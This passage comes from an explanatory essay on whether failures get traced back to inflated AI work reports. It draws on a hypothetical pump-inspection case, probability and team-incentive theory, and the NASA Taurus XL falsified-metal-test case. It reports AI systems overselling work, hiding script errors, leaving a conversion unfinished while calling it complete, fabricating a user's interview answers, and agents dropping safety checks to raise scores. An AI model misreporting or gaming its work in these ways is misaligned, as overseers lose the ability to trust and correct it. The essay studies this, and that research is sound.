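# Whether real-world failures are traced back to false AI work reports

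## What tracing a failure to a false report involves

AI systems that do a piece of work usually also write the report on it. For example, a system that changes a computer program tells its user that the program works and the tests pass. The user often acts on that report, because checking the work properly would mean redoing much of it. Some of these reports are false, and the damage can take months to appear. By then, the people dealing with it may not connect it to anything an AI wrote.

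Suppose a water company has an AI system inspect its pumps using vibration readings and camera pictures. In February the system reports that it has fully inspected pump 14 and found the bearings sound. In fact, the vibration sensor on pump 14 returned an error, which the system's log recorded, so the system had only the pictures. In October a bearing seizes, the pump stops, and part of a town has no water for a day.

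The February message is an *inflated report*, meaning a statement about finished work that makes the work look more complete, better tested or safer than the evidence available to the statement's author supports. The definition doesn't depend on intent, so the report is inflated even if the system misread its log or its training favoured confident reports. The term covers only statements about work done. It excludes wrong actions by an AI system, such as deleting the wrong database, and wrong advice, such as quoting a customer the wrong refund rule, though both can also cause failures that somebody has to explain.

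The water company is the *overseer*, the person or organisation that assigns the AI's work, accepts its reports and can change how the AI is used or trained. The *lag* is the eight months between the report and the breakdown. The *proximate cause* is the event that directly produced the outage, here the seized bearing. A *root cause* is an earlier condition without which the bearing would not have seized. It might be a worn seal that had been letting grease out since the winter, and in that case a vibration reading in February would have shown the bearing running rough. The report's part in the failure was to let the pump stay in service with a worn seal. *Tracing* means following the failure back through its physical causes to that particular report.

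### The five links

For the October breakdown to improve the AI's later reports, five things have to happen in order.

1. Someone notices the failure.
2. Someone judges it worth explaining, and doesn't simply repair the pump.
3. An investigation finds the physical cause, here the worn seal and the dry bearing.
4. Someone follows that cause to the report on which the company kept the pump running, and compares the report with the log.
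5. The finding changes the AI or its oversight. Information from a failure that changes the AI's training, its use or the checks on its reports is a *corrective signal*.

Tracing fails at the first step when normal variation hides the failure. If the bearing drags without seizing, the pump might deliver four per cent less water. The town's demand varies by more than that from day to day, so nobody notices that anything has failed.

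The second breaks when people put the failure down to bad luck. Everyone knows that pump 14 has stopped, but the company runs 200 pumps and loses a few every year however well it inspects them. The *base rate* is how often work of a given kind fails even after an honest report. Knowing this, the repair crew fits a new bearing and closes the job. This is reasonable, because one breakdown of a kind that happens anyway is weak evidence about any single inspection (how weak can be calculated).

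The fourth breaks when another party is at fault. This time the company does investigate, finds the worn seal and sends a complaint to the firm that made it. The seal may really have been defective, but the company stops before asking why a pump with a bad seal passed inspection.

The third link tends to break for more mundane reasons, such as the crew scrapping the old bearing before anyone examined it. The fifth breaks if the engineer who read the log cannot reach anyone who could change the system. A long lag makes every link more likely to break, because after eight months the company may have deleted the log or moved to a different model.

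Even if each of the five links held in four cases out of five, independently of the rest, the whole chain would hold in only about one case in three. In practice the links are not independent, because a breakdown that kills someone brings investigators, money and lawyers all at once, while one that annoys a few hundred households may bring none of them.

### Tracing and blame

*Blame* means holding a party answerable for a failure, and it can happen without tracing. The water company might dismiss the technician who last greased the pump, or recover its costs from the seal maker, without anyone opening the February report. Madeleine Elish calls somebody in the technician's position a *moral crumple zone*, a person who takes the blame for a failure of an automated system over which they had little control. Tracing can also happen without blame, as when an engineer finds the sensor error in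 the log and the company changes the software to report a missing reading as "not inspected", without holding anyone answerable.

The second outcome does much more to improve the quality of later reports. Misplaced blame changes the wrong party's behaviour. The next technician greases pumps more carefully, while the AI system reports as it did before.

Researchers who study AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps) also use the term *failure attribution*, which means using a log to identify which agent and which step caused a task to fail. This is narrower than tracing. It starts from a failure somebody has already noticed, and it helps with the fourth link when a log survives.

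### Evidence that AI systems inflate their reports

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argued that current AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He based the essay mostly on his own use of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

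One of his stories contains a small but complete trace. He had an AI set up some new computers with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the AI told him that the job was done. He noticed the failure when he began to use the machines, asked about it, and found that the AI had a record of the failure and had left it out of its report. All five links were short, and the fifth amounted to a repair. He had three advantages that the water company lacks: he both assigned the work and used the result, the lag was short, and he had only one report to suspect.

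The usual evidence of good work can mislead. In another case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program pause one job while it works on another. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program calling the old ones. It did no testing, and it described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. The existing tests passed because they exercised code the model hadn't changed, so anyone looking back later would have found what looked like a finished task and a clean test run.

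When Greenblatt asked a model directly whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. Using a second AI as a reviewer helped less than one might hope, because the first AI's write-ups sometimes persuaded the reviewer that the work was sound. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

Greenblatt sees this behaviour mostly on large, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and he often leaves agents running unattended for long periods. He expects much less of it where a programmer works closely with the AI on ordinary software. He has not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously deliberate lie, and in many of his examples he can't clearly separate a bad tendency from a lack of ability. He gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a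 year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to usefulness, and about a 45% chance that it will be virtually gone, on tasks as hard for the models of that time as his are for today's. But he thinks something similar will very likely persist in work that is very difficult to check. This matters for tracing because, when nobody can judge the work on delivery, a later failure may be the first sign that the report was wrong.

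One person's experience, however detailed, isn't enough to estimate a rate. Partly in response to Greenblatt's writing, the research organisation Transluce tried to measure one in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), which covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some sessions came from Transluce's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers.

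Transluce's definition of *overselling* is close to that of an inflated report. An agent oversells when a reasonable user, reading its messages, would think the work materially better, more complete or more verified than the evidence in the session supports. The agent must also have been able to give an accurate statement easily, such as "I did not run the tests". A caveat excuses the agent only if it names the specific gap, so inviting the user to report any issues is not enough when the tests never ran. A claim still counts as overselling if the agent later corrects it.

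An AI model, Claude Opus 5, judged each session against a written rubric, which the researchers had revised after trying it on 100 random sessions. They compared the model's verdicts with a small set they had labelled by hand. They also had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make the best case against any verdict of "severe". A severe case had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as broken code going live after being reported as working.

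The judge found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 sessions from the public dataset and severe overselling in 1.8%, or about 86 sessions. Among 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 5.7% and 0.1%. The rates differ so much between the two datasets that neither can be assumed to hold in another workplace.

The larger figure includes some very minor cases. In one borderline case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it could not log in to see the page. The user could check that at a glance. In a severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned product and record the answers for other agents to rely on. Its question tool was broken and returned an empty reply to all sixteen questions. The agent invented an answer to each one, recorded the answers as the user's decisions and saved the file. The user caught this immediately because they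 knew no interview had taken place, but a colleague who opened the file six months later would not have known that.

Transluce lists several caveats to its study. The judge had only the transcript, so it often could not determine how much a skipped test mattered. Its instructions were to treat unknown consequences as absent, which probably lowers the count of severe cases. Misleading omissions were harder to catch than false statements. Different models did different tasks, so the results can't be used to rank them. Opus 4.6 also accounts for 3,741 of the 4,788 public sessions, so the study and Greenblatt's essay mostly describe the same model and only partly confirm each other.

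The bigger gap for tracing is that Transluce did not follow the code after the session ended. It counted reports that claimed more than their evidence supported, but did not establish which of those 86 sessions, if any, later led to a failure.

### Does bad work expose itself?

On one view none of this needs special attention, because bad work fails, failure is expensive, and false reporting therefore corrects itself. The argument needs four premises:

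1. Bad work sooner or later fails in use.
2. Whoever pays for the failure notices it.
3. They can tell whose work was at fault.
4. They respond, by fixing the design, changing supplier or paying less, until inflating reports stops being worthwhile.

Ordinary engineering strongly supports this view. Engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. John Wentworth doubts that this method will be enough for advanced AI, but he grants at the start of *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that it works well in most fields.

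The economist Robin Hanson made a more ambitious case in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias in 2019. Economists have long studied what happens when a principal pays an agent whose actions and knowledge the principal can't fully see. The extra that the agent can earn from being hard to watch is called an "agency rent". Models in this literature usually assume perfectly rational agents, and Hanson points out that they still typically find limited and modest losses. He was answering a claim about catastrophe and wasn't discussing work reports, but the point carries over, and it is strong because it doesn't depend on tracing. A water company can correct a problem without knowing which report was false if it counts its breakdowns, finds more of them since it bought the inspection system and cancels the contract.

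In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson objected to Hanson that economists' models are brittle and rarely include agents more intelligent than their principals. The point about intelligence has less force for pump inspections, because economists had in mind agents such as a contractor who knows more than the client about what he did. But Hanson's own list of what makes agents hard to manage counts against the self-correction view. It includes hidden actions, noisy information about outcomes and a loose connection between effort and outcome, all of which are present in the case of Pump 14.

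The opposing view is that a failure corrects nothing until somebody traces it. It too rests on premises that one can accept or reject separately:

1. People correct the problems they can see.
2. Rewarding the appearance of few problems encourages hiding them as well as solving them.
3. Some harm arrives too late for trial and error to deal with it.

Wentworth supports the second premise with the example of a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on his dashboard. The developers stop the program from issuing the messages, so it fails silently. The dashboard improves, but the customers are no better off and in time are probably worse off. He thinks training AI models on human ratings of their output has the same effect, removing some faults and making the remaining ones harder to see. His example for the third premise is leaded petrol, which made engines run more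 smoothly. The harm took decades of large-scale use to show, and no laboratory test of reasonable length would have revealed it.

Paul Christiano made a related argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He wrote that trial and error is powerful for any goal that people can measure easily over a short time, and that machine learning will widen the gap between progress on those goals and progress on the rest. For example, he contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime. For the water company, the contrast would be between completed inspections and sound pumps. Christiano concedes that for a while people will notice such gaps and patch them with better measures and ad hoc restrictions. He expects this to fail later, as the system becomes too complicated for people to reason about. His argument therefore gives no particular reason to think that a water company today can't fix its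 own inspection reports.

Wentworth argues that hiding problems is very dangerous, but he also asks why organisations that do it all the time have not destroyed us. He answers that they lacked the power to, and that important problems often come to light only after a disaster. His answer is easier to accept in the pump case, where human survival is not at stake. A company can live with bad inspection reports for decades, paying for a few extra pumps each year, so its survival does not show that the reports have improved.

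Much of the disagreement is about whether people can tell whose work was at fault. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives aviation and self-driving cars as fields where market incentives can favour safety, provided that it is clear who caused a harm and that liability is settled. It gives social media as a field without those conditions. This version of the optimistic view therefore requires something like the fourth link. The requirement is slightly weaker, because a court can make an airline pay without anyone finding the record that let a bad part through.

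The pessimistic view is too strong if taken literally, because the cancelled contract was a correction even though nobody traced a failure to a false report. But correcting false reports by judging results requires many similar jobs, a short lag and a known base rate, and it is crude even then. An honest inspection system that writes "not inspected" beside pump 14 looks worse in February than one that falsely claims a full inspection. The honest system's advantage is that it prevents a breakdown in October, so a company comparing the two in the spring won't yet see the benefit and may well drop the honest one.

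Greenblatt's view is between those of the two camps. He thinks commercial pressure will fairly quickly reduce the overselling that customers can easily notice and measure, but he is somewhat sceptical, though unsure, that it will reduce the rest.

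## How much one failure can prove

When pump 14 stopped in October, the repair crew blamed bad luck. How reasonable that was depends on how often reports are inflated and how often jobs fail with and without inflated reports. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the AI system inspects each of the company's 200 pumps once a year, and a job fails if the pump breaks down before its next inspection. Suppose also that 5% of reports are inflated. Jobs with honest reports fail 2% of the time, and jobs with inflated reports fail 10% of the time because some worn parts stay in service.

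In 1,000 inspections, 950 have honest reports, and 19 of those pumps break down. The other 50 have inflated reports, and 5 of those pumps break down. So 5 of the 24 breakdowns, about 21%, have an inflated report behind them. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.05 × 0.10) ÷ (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.019) ≈ 0.21

A crew that always blames bad luck will be right in about four cases out of five. It will be right slightly more often if the question is whether an inflated report let the breakdown happen, since some of the pumps with inflated reports would have failed even after an honest inspection. If those pumps carry the ordinary 2% risk plus an extra 8%, inflated reports account for only 4 of the 24 breakdowns, or one in six.

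A breakdown still helps anyone who has the logs decide which reports to check. About one in five reports checked after a breakdown is inflated, compared with one in twenty checked at random. But checking only after breakdowns misses 45 of the 50 inflated reports, because those pumps kept running.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If honestly inspected pumps failed only once in a thousand jobs, there would be an 84% chance that a single breakdown followed an inflated report. With the original failure rates, the chance would be about 73% if inflated reports were as common as the overselling that Transluce's judge found in public coding sessions (34.7%). But many of those cases were minor and would hardly make failure five times as likely.

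### Several failures from one source

In the calculation so far, inflated reports occur at random. Suppose instead that an inspection system inflates either all of its reports or none of them, and that the company initially thinks there is a 5% chance that it inflates them all. Evidence about the report on one job is then also evidence about the reports on all the others.

The calculation is easiest in odds, and a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. A failure is five times as likely if the system inflates its reports (10% against 2%), so each failure multiplies the odds that it inflates by 5. A success is slightly less likely if it inflates (90% against 98%), so each success multiplies those odds by about 0.92.

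| Record | Odds that the system inflates | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No jobs yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 failure in 1 job | 5 to 19 | 21% |
| 2 failures in 2 jobs | 25 to 19 | 57% |
| 2 failures in 20 jobs | 0.28 to 1 | 22% |
| No failures in 20 jobs | 1 to 104 | 1% |
| 7 failures in 70 jobs | 19 to 1 | 95% |

If a system fails at two jobs out of two, it more likely than not inflates its reports. If it also succeeds at eighteen other jobs, that probability falls to roughly what it would be after one failure in one job. An investigator who has detailed records of each failure but no count of the successes can't calculate this probability.

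Counting breakdowns would soon expose a system that inflates every report. In the first year, about 20 of the 200 pumps would break down, where the company expected 4, and the company could cancel the contract without opening any logs. The self-correction view works best in this case. But both Greenblatt and Transluce describe systems that inflate some of their reports, and those systems are much harder to detect by counting breakdowns.

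### What records buy

If the system inflates 5% of its reports, the company's overall failure rate rises from 2% to 2.4%. To notice this from breakdowns alone, the company has to compare a period before the change with a period after it. The standard formula for the number of jobs needed in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning a 5% chance of announcing a change when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size if it is real. With rates of 0.02 and 0.024, the bracket comes to 0.0430 and the squared difference to 0.000016, so n is about 21,100.

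A company that does 200 inspections a year would need more than a century for each period. A supplier serving 500 such companies would reach 21,100 inspections in under three months, but it would need every customer's breakdown records and would still have to wait for the pumps to fail. By then it may have replaced the model. The comparison also assumes that nothing else changed. A dry summer that made the pumps work harder could easily move the failure rate by 0.4 percentage points.

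Now suppose auditors have compared reports with logs and labelled each report honest or inflated. The company can then directly compare the 2% breakdown rate for honest reports with the 10% rate for inflated ones. The bracket becomes 0.1096 and the squared difference 0.0064, so about 135 jobs of each kind are enough. This figure is a little low, because fewer than three breakdowns would be expected in the honest group and the formula is unreliable with such small counts. Correcting for this raises it to about 160.

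Labelling greatly reduces the number of jobs needed because unlabelled data dilute the effect. It makes the difference between the failure rates twenty times as large, and the number of jobs needed is inversely proportional to the square of that difference. Results vary more at a 10% failure rate than at 2%, which offsets part of this reduction.

Auditors must first find those 135 inflated reports. If one report in twenty is inflated, they need to check about 2,700 at random, or about 2,200 if the company keeps all the honest ones in the comparison. Reading that many logs is a lot of work, but far less than waiting to see what happens after 42,000 inspections. Auditors can also measure how often the system inflates its reports before any pump has failed.

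A pump in a flooded chamber may be both harder to inspect and more likely to break, so some of the audit's gap between 2% and 10% could come from where the pumps are and not from the reports. The company would need to compare pumps in similar conditions to separate these effects.

### When many steps share one outcome

Pump 14 had one inspector, but in a larger system one AI agent might plan the inspections, a second read the sensors and a third write the reports. The company might see only whether the pumps ran. Working out how much each decision contributed to a result is the *credit assignment problem*.

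In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the difficulty of judging many decisions by one final result. A chess program makes a great many decisions in a game and then learns only whether it won. Dividing the credit equally works when the decisions are largely independent, but Minsky thought that machines built this way would be weak at solving problems. One early program tried to learn programming by crediting individual instructions whenever the whole program worked, and it took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky's remedy was to break a task into parts and judge each part separately. He did not prove that a final result can never teach anything.

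Later work supports that caution. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment in language models. One common training method gives every part of an answer the same credit. This works for shorter tasks but becomes less informative as tasks get longer, because a wrong tool call at the third step gets the same penalty as dozens of correct steps after it.

The cleanest way to measure a step's contribution to a failure is to restore the situation just before that step, try a different action, and compare the results over many repetitions. Developers can sometimes do this with software, but nobody can return pump 14 to its condition in February.

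Without a replay, even a complete text log may not show whether a step helped or did harm. Zhang proves this with a small construction, adapted here to pumps. Suppose a system uses method A on hot pumps and method B on cool ones, the log omits the temperature, and every inspection succeeds. The log would be identical whether A works on all pumps and B only on cool ones, or B works on all pumps and A only on hot ones. Yet A is the better method in the first case and the worse in the second. Neither collecting more logs nor adding the temperature to them would distinguish the two cases, because the system never uses both methods on equally hot pumps. Somebody would have to try method B on a hot pump, or method A on a cool one, and see whether the inspection still succeeded.

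### Holmström's theorem about teams

*Moral hazard* is the temptation to take less care when someone else bears part of the cost. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof of a 1982 theorem by the economist Bengt Holmström. The theorem assumes that each member of a team chooses how hard to work and that effort is costly. Nobody can observe anyone else's effort, only the team's total output, and the members divide exactly what the team produces. Under these conditions, no rule for dividing the output makes it in every member's interest to work at the efficient level, which maximises output minus the cost of effort.

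The proof depends on not knowing who slacked. At the efficient level of effort, a member who slacks enough to lower output by £1 saves about £1 worth of effort. To deter this, the rule must take at least £1 from the slacker. In a team of ten, any member could be responsible, so the rule must take £1 from each, or £10 in all. But output has fallen by only £1, so people who divide exactly what they produce can lose only £1 between them.

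Shared outcomes can still discipline a team if the team can lose more than the shortfall. A contract can pay each member a fixed sum if output reaches the target and nothing if it falls short. Everyone then has a reason to work, even though nobody can identify a slacker. The theorem therefore rules out discipline through shared outcomes only when the team must divide exactly what it makes.

That restriction need not apply to AI agents. Because a training reward is a number, a developer can give each of the ten agents the full team reward. Under Holmström's other assumptions, each agent would then gain the whole value of its own effort and have no reason to slack.

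The statistical difficulty carries over better to AI agents, because it depends only on the noise, whatever the agents' motives. Holmström's model leaves out bad luck, so any shortfall proves that somebody slacked. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) adds random variation and finds that contracts based on joint output cost more as teams grow. One slacker lowers the total by the same amount in any team, while the random variation in the total grows with the number of members. Suppose that slacking lowers output by twice the standard deviation (the typical random variation) of one member's output, that members' luck is independent, and that the manager accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. A single result would then reveal the slacking 64% of the time if the slacker works alone, 26% of the time in a team of four, and 11% of the time in a team of 25.

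*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether AI agents respond to incentives as Holmström's workers do. Agents chose between a reward of their own and paying to uncover a hazard that threatened another agent. The experiment tested willingness to check and included no inflated reports. With the partner's behaviour fixed, the theory predicts that an agent will check once its share of the team's reward exceeds 0.35 plus the cost of checking. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched within 0.013 of the predicted share on average, and Claude Opus 4.8 within 0.030. Anthropic's Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the cases where checking would not increase its payoff, although it had worked out the payoffs correctly. When its partner was also free to choose, Fable 5 stopped checking altogether at the highest cost. The theory therefore predicts some models' behaviour well in some settings,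 but an overseer can't assume in advance that it will hold.

The same experiments show that a higher success rate doesn't prove that agents have become more careful. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 so that its teams scored better. Their success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while their rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the practice cases, the hazard was always the option that looked most valuable, and the agents had learned to avoid that option without checking. When the hazard no longer followed that pattern, their success rate fell to 12.5%. It fell to zero when the hazard was always the option that looked least valuable.

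Agents that share a reward can also stop contributing for reasons outside Holmström's model. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs in which one agent planned and the other carried out the reasoning. During training, the second agent came to do little more than copy or summarise the first agent's output. The paper traced part of this problem to a term in the training formula that favoured shorter conversations. Removing the term reduced the problem but did not end it.

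Developers can try to give each agent credit for its own contribution. The *Shapley value* does this by averaging what an agent adds to every possible subset of the team. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the computation becomes unmanageable for large teams. A team of ten agents has 1,024 subsets, and a team of thirty has more than a billion.

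### Failures with a distinctive signature

Accident investigators can reasonably object that they don't usually work from failure rates, and that they learn much more from a breakdown than that a pump stopped. They can sometimes trace a rare failure to its cause from a single event if it has a distinctive physical signature.

Economic theory gives some support to the idea that measuring more features of an outcome helps. *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, extends Holmström's problem to output with several dimensions. Efficient sharing rules generally exist if the number of dimensions exceeds the total number of choices the members make, divided by one less than the number of members. For ten members making one choice each, the threshold is 10 ÷ 9, so two dimensions are enough. Measuring a second feature of the outcome can therefore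 make a large difference to incentives, though the result does not show how to identify who was at fault.

In the pump example, suppose an engineer takes the bearing apart and finds a pattern of wear that takes many months to form. Suppose this pattern appears in half the breakdowns that follow inflated reports but in only 1% of the others, because an honest inspection would nearly always have caught it. The finding then multiplies the odds that the report was inflated by 50, which raises the probability after this one breakdown from 21% to about 93%. The engineer can use the February log, with its sensor error, to settle whether the report was inflated, and the wear helps to establish that the missing reading mattered.

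This works only if somebody keeps the bearing and knows what an earlier inspection would have found. A signature may also lead to a faulty part but not to the record that let the part through. Even two failures of the same kind may not be enough, as NASA found after losing two rockets whose nose cones did not open.

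## Two NASA launch failures and a falsified metal test

Both rockets were Taurus XLs, small launchers that the American company Orbital Sciences built. NASA blamed both losses on aluminium parts whose supplier had falsified their test results. It published that explanation ten years after the first failure, and the second rocket flew and failed in the meantime. People falsified the results without AI, so the case is a precedent for tracing failures to false reports, not evidence about AI systems.

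### The loss of the Orbiting Carbon Observatory

The first rocket lifted off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California on 24 February 2009, carrying a satellite that was to measure carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A *fairing*, a nose cone in two halves that open like a clamshell, protected the satellite in the lower atmosphere. The rocket should have dropped the fairing as soon as the air was too thin to overheat the satellite, but the fairing stayed on. According to NASA's *Overview of the Orbiting Carbon Observatory (OCO) Mishap Investigation Results* (2009), the extra weight left the rocket 300 metres per second, or about 4%, short of orbital speed. Any pieces that survived re-entry fell into the Pacific near Antarctica.

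The proximate cause was fairly easy to establish. Sensors in the fairing indicated that it had not separated, and a simulated rocket carrying the extra weight followed the same path as the real one. Finding out why was much harder. To open the fairing, an electrical system sets off a small charge of explosive cord inside three *frangible joints*, aluminium parts that are meant to break when the cord explodes. Two of the joints, the side rails, hold the halves of the fairing together along their length. The third, the base ring, holds the fairing to the rocket. Once all three have broken, gas-driven thrusters push the halves apart.

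NASA's investigation board held 78 interviews, collected more than 2,000 documents and tested hardware, but it had no wreckage. It could not find a root cause but named four possible reasons the fairing had stayed on. NASA's *Overview of the Glory Mishap Investigation Results for Public Release* states that engineers took corrective action on all four before the next launch, but it describes only two of those actions.

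| Possible cause | The 2009 board's main advice | Repair before the next launch |
|---|---|---|
| The base ring did not break completely | Use aluminium with a traceable history and test each batch | Not described |
| Too little current reached the explosives | Record peak currents in flight | Not described |
| The hot gas system gave the thrusters too little pressure | Modify and test the system, or replace it | A cold gas system, with an added pressure sensor |
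| An explosive cord snagged on a side rail fitting | Reroute the cord or fit a barrier | Silicone to prevent snagging |

The board's advice about aluminium came close to NASA's eventual conclusion. The board recommended replacing any joint whose metal lacked a "traceable pedigree", and its advice covered the side rails as well as the base ring. But a pedigree consists largely of certificates, so metal with a falsified certificate can still have a complete pedigree. The board also recommended testing samples from each batch, which offered better protection because it didn't rely on the supplier's word. Whether or not Orbital followed this advice, the next rocket flew with aluminium from the same supplier.

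NASA flew the Taurus XL even though its own engineering safety office had recommended grounding it, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Launched Glory Despite Open Component Questions*.

### The loss of Glory

On 4 March 2011, another Taurus XL took off from Vandenberg carrying Glory, a satellite for studying sunlight and airborne particles. It was the first Taurus launch since 2009. The fairing again failed to separate, and Glory also fell back to Earth.

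In *Glory Lost*, Anderson (2011) quoted Bill Nye, then head of the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration, as saying, "It shows us again that space is hard." He added that the rocket had now failed on three of its nine flights. With that record, another loss hardly needs a special explanation, and a less determined customer might have looked no further. NASA began assembling a new board the same morning.

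The Glory board had no wreckage either, but it had readings from the new pressure sensor, which engineers had added to confirm that the thrusters worked. The readings showed that the cold gas system had performed properly and that the base ring had separated, so the board could rule out both as causes. It then compared the remaining flight data with models of the fairing's behavior. The only reasonable match was a fairing in which one side rail had failed to break fully near its front end, beside the nose cap.

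The board had narrowed the fault to one end of one joint, but it could not say why the rail had held. It blamed the limited telemetry (measurements radioed from the rocket) and the missing hardware. It considered two explanations most likely, though it rated them only "possible":

- The rubber holder that keeps the explosive cord in position might have slumped under the acceleration and vibration of launch, leaving the charge unable to break the whole rail.
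- Some other part of the joint, or several parts together, might have behaved unexpectedly in flight conditions that nobody had tested.

The board found no evidence that anyone had ever carried out a detailed failure analysis of the joint.

Neither explanation involved a false certificate. The board warned that loose manufacturing controls could let the material's properties vary, but it was referring to Orbital's controls. It recommended that Orbital tighten them, analyse how the joint could fail and test it under realistic conditions. The board drew its technical knowledge from NASA, Orbital and Ensign-Bickford, which made the joint assembly. Its list of sources did not include the aluminium supplier, Sapa Profiles of Portland, Oregon.

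Orbital may well have deserved the criticism, since a better-tested joint might have exposed bad metal before launch. But if the inquiry had ended there, Orbital would have improved its own work and its supplier would have changed nothing. NASA published the board's findings in February 2013, according to eoPortal's *Glory Atmospheric Monitoring*, and employees at Sapa kept falsifying tests until September 2015.

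If NASA's final explanation is right, the hot gas system and the cord had not caused the 2009 failure, and repairing them left the real fault in place. The repairs also made the rocket look safer than it was. Addressing every possible cause is reasonable when nobody can identify the actual one, but it protects the next flight only if the actual cause is among them and the repair fixes it. The most useful change turned out to be the sensor, which did not prevent the second failure but made it much easier to investigate.

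Waiting for certainty would have had a drawback too, because it would have delayed Glory for years. NASA might have taken even longer to find its answer without the evidence from the second failure.

### From the joint to the certificate

NASA's Launch Services Program, which had bought both launches, kept investigating. On 30 April 2019 NASA announced that it had traced the technical root cause of both failures to Sapa's aluminium *extrusions*, lengths of metal shaped by being pushed through a die. Sapa had altered test results and supplied false certificates for the extrusions in the side rails.

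NASA published an updated public summary of the investigation the same day, and press accounts describe its main findings. Investigators had no wreckage, so they tested samples of similar joints, according to Quartz's *Metal fraud cost NASA two satellites worth $700 million*. They concluded that Sapa's parts were probably too thick for the explosive charge to break. Ars Technica's *After a decade, NASA finally reveals root cause of two failed rocket* (2019) reports that the evidence of falsification came from Sapa's own handwritten test records. The records showed changes to more than 2,000 results between about 1996 and 2006, affecting more than 200 customers. Neither article explains how investigators traced the problem from the suspect joint to the certificate for its metal.

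In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) of a former production manager at the plant, prosecutors alleged that a NASA contractor bought extrusions on about 2 April 2002, and that the plant sent the contractor that certificate, with falsified results, on about 20 May. They also alleged that extrusions supplied under the same NASA contract went into the rockets launched in 2009 and 2011. The manager was legally presumed innocent.

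If that certificate covered the metal in the rockets, the lag from certificate to failure was nearly seven years for the first launch and nearly nine for the second. The production manager left the plant around February 2009, the month of the first loss.

It is less clear who discovered the falsification. NASA says its technical investigation led its inspector general and the Justice Department to get involved. Hydro, the Norwegian company that bought Sapa in 2017, says Sapa learned of the altered records in 2015, stopped the practice at once, and told the government and its customers. According to an internal NASA memo reported by NBC Washington, NASA's inspectors investigated Sapa that same year. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019) with Sapa's parent company gave the companies no credit for voluntary disclosure because they had not come forward voluntarily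 and in time.

The public accounts are compatible with two orders of events. NASA may have traced the failure back to the false certificates, or somebody at Sapa may have exposed the certificates first and NASA then connected them with a joint it already suspected. The order affects what the case can teach about tracing.

The misconduct could also be discovered without a launch failure, because someone complained about it. In the same agreement, the parent company listed among its remedies that it had parted with an employee who failed to properly investigate and report the complaint. The agreement does not date the complaint, so it may have come too late to save either satellite.

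### How employees changed the results

The falsified records came from *tensile tests*, in which a machine slowly stretches a small sample of metal until it breaks. The test measures the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently, the greatest stress it can bear, and how far it stretches before breaking. If any result fell outside the specification, the plant was supposed to retest the metal or scrap it.

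The U.S. Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results* describes the two main ways the companies admitted to avoiding this. From about 1996 to 2006, a plant manager led a scheme to alter results on paper. The testing lab faxed its handwritten results to the plant, where employees changed failing numbers into passing ones. Someone then typed the new numbers onto a certificate for the customer.

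Sending samples to an independent lab did not necessarily help, because even accurate results reached the customer through the same office. According to the indictment, employees altered the outside lab's certificates in the same way, sometimes with correction fluid. Some of the certificates were printed with a warning that false entries could be a crime.

From about 2002 to September 2015, Dennis Balius, the supervisor of Sapa's main testing lab, led a scheme to change test results in the company's computer systems. He also told employees to run the testing machines too fast or cut the samples incorrectly. An auditor could find a changed result by comparing the certificate with the original record, but would probably find a badly run test harder to detect because its original record can match the certificate.

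Balius pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud in July 2017. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Supervisor at Portland, Oregon-Area Manufacturing Company Pleads Guilty*, he admitted that he and his technicians had altered results when the shipping department wanted an order rushed, because on-time delivery helped employees earn bonuses. He also admitted that his employer had counted more than 4,000 alterations, which allowed over $6.8 million in sales. A court sentenced him to three years in prison.

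The plant manager's scheme covered up test results below the required minimum, which suggests the metal was too weak or stretched too little. It isn't obvious why such metal would fail to break. Soft aluminium can bulge where harder aluminium would snap, but Quartz describes the problem as thickness, which a tensile test does not measure. The certificate could still have mattered whether the problem was softness or thickness, because an honest one would have sent the batch for retesting or scrap.

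### What Sapa disputes

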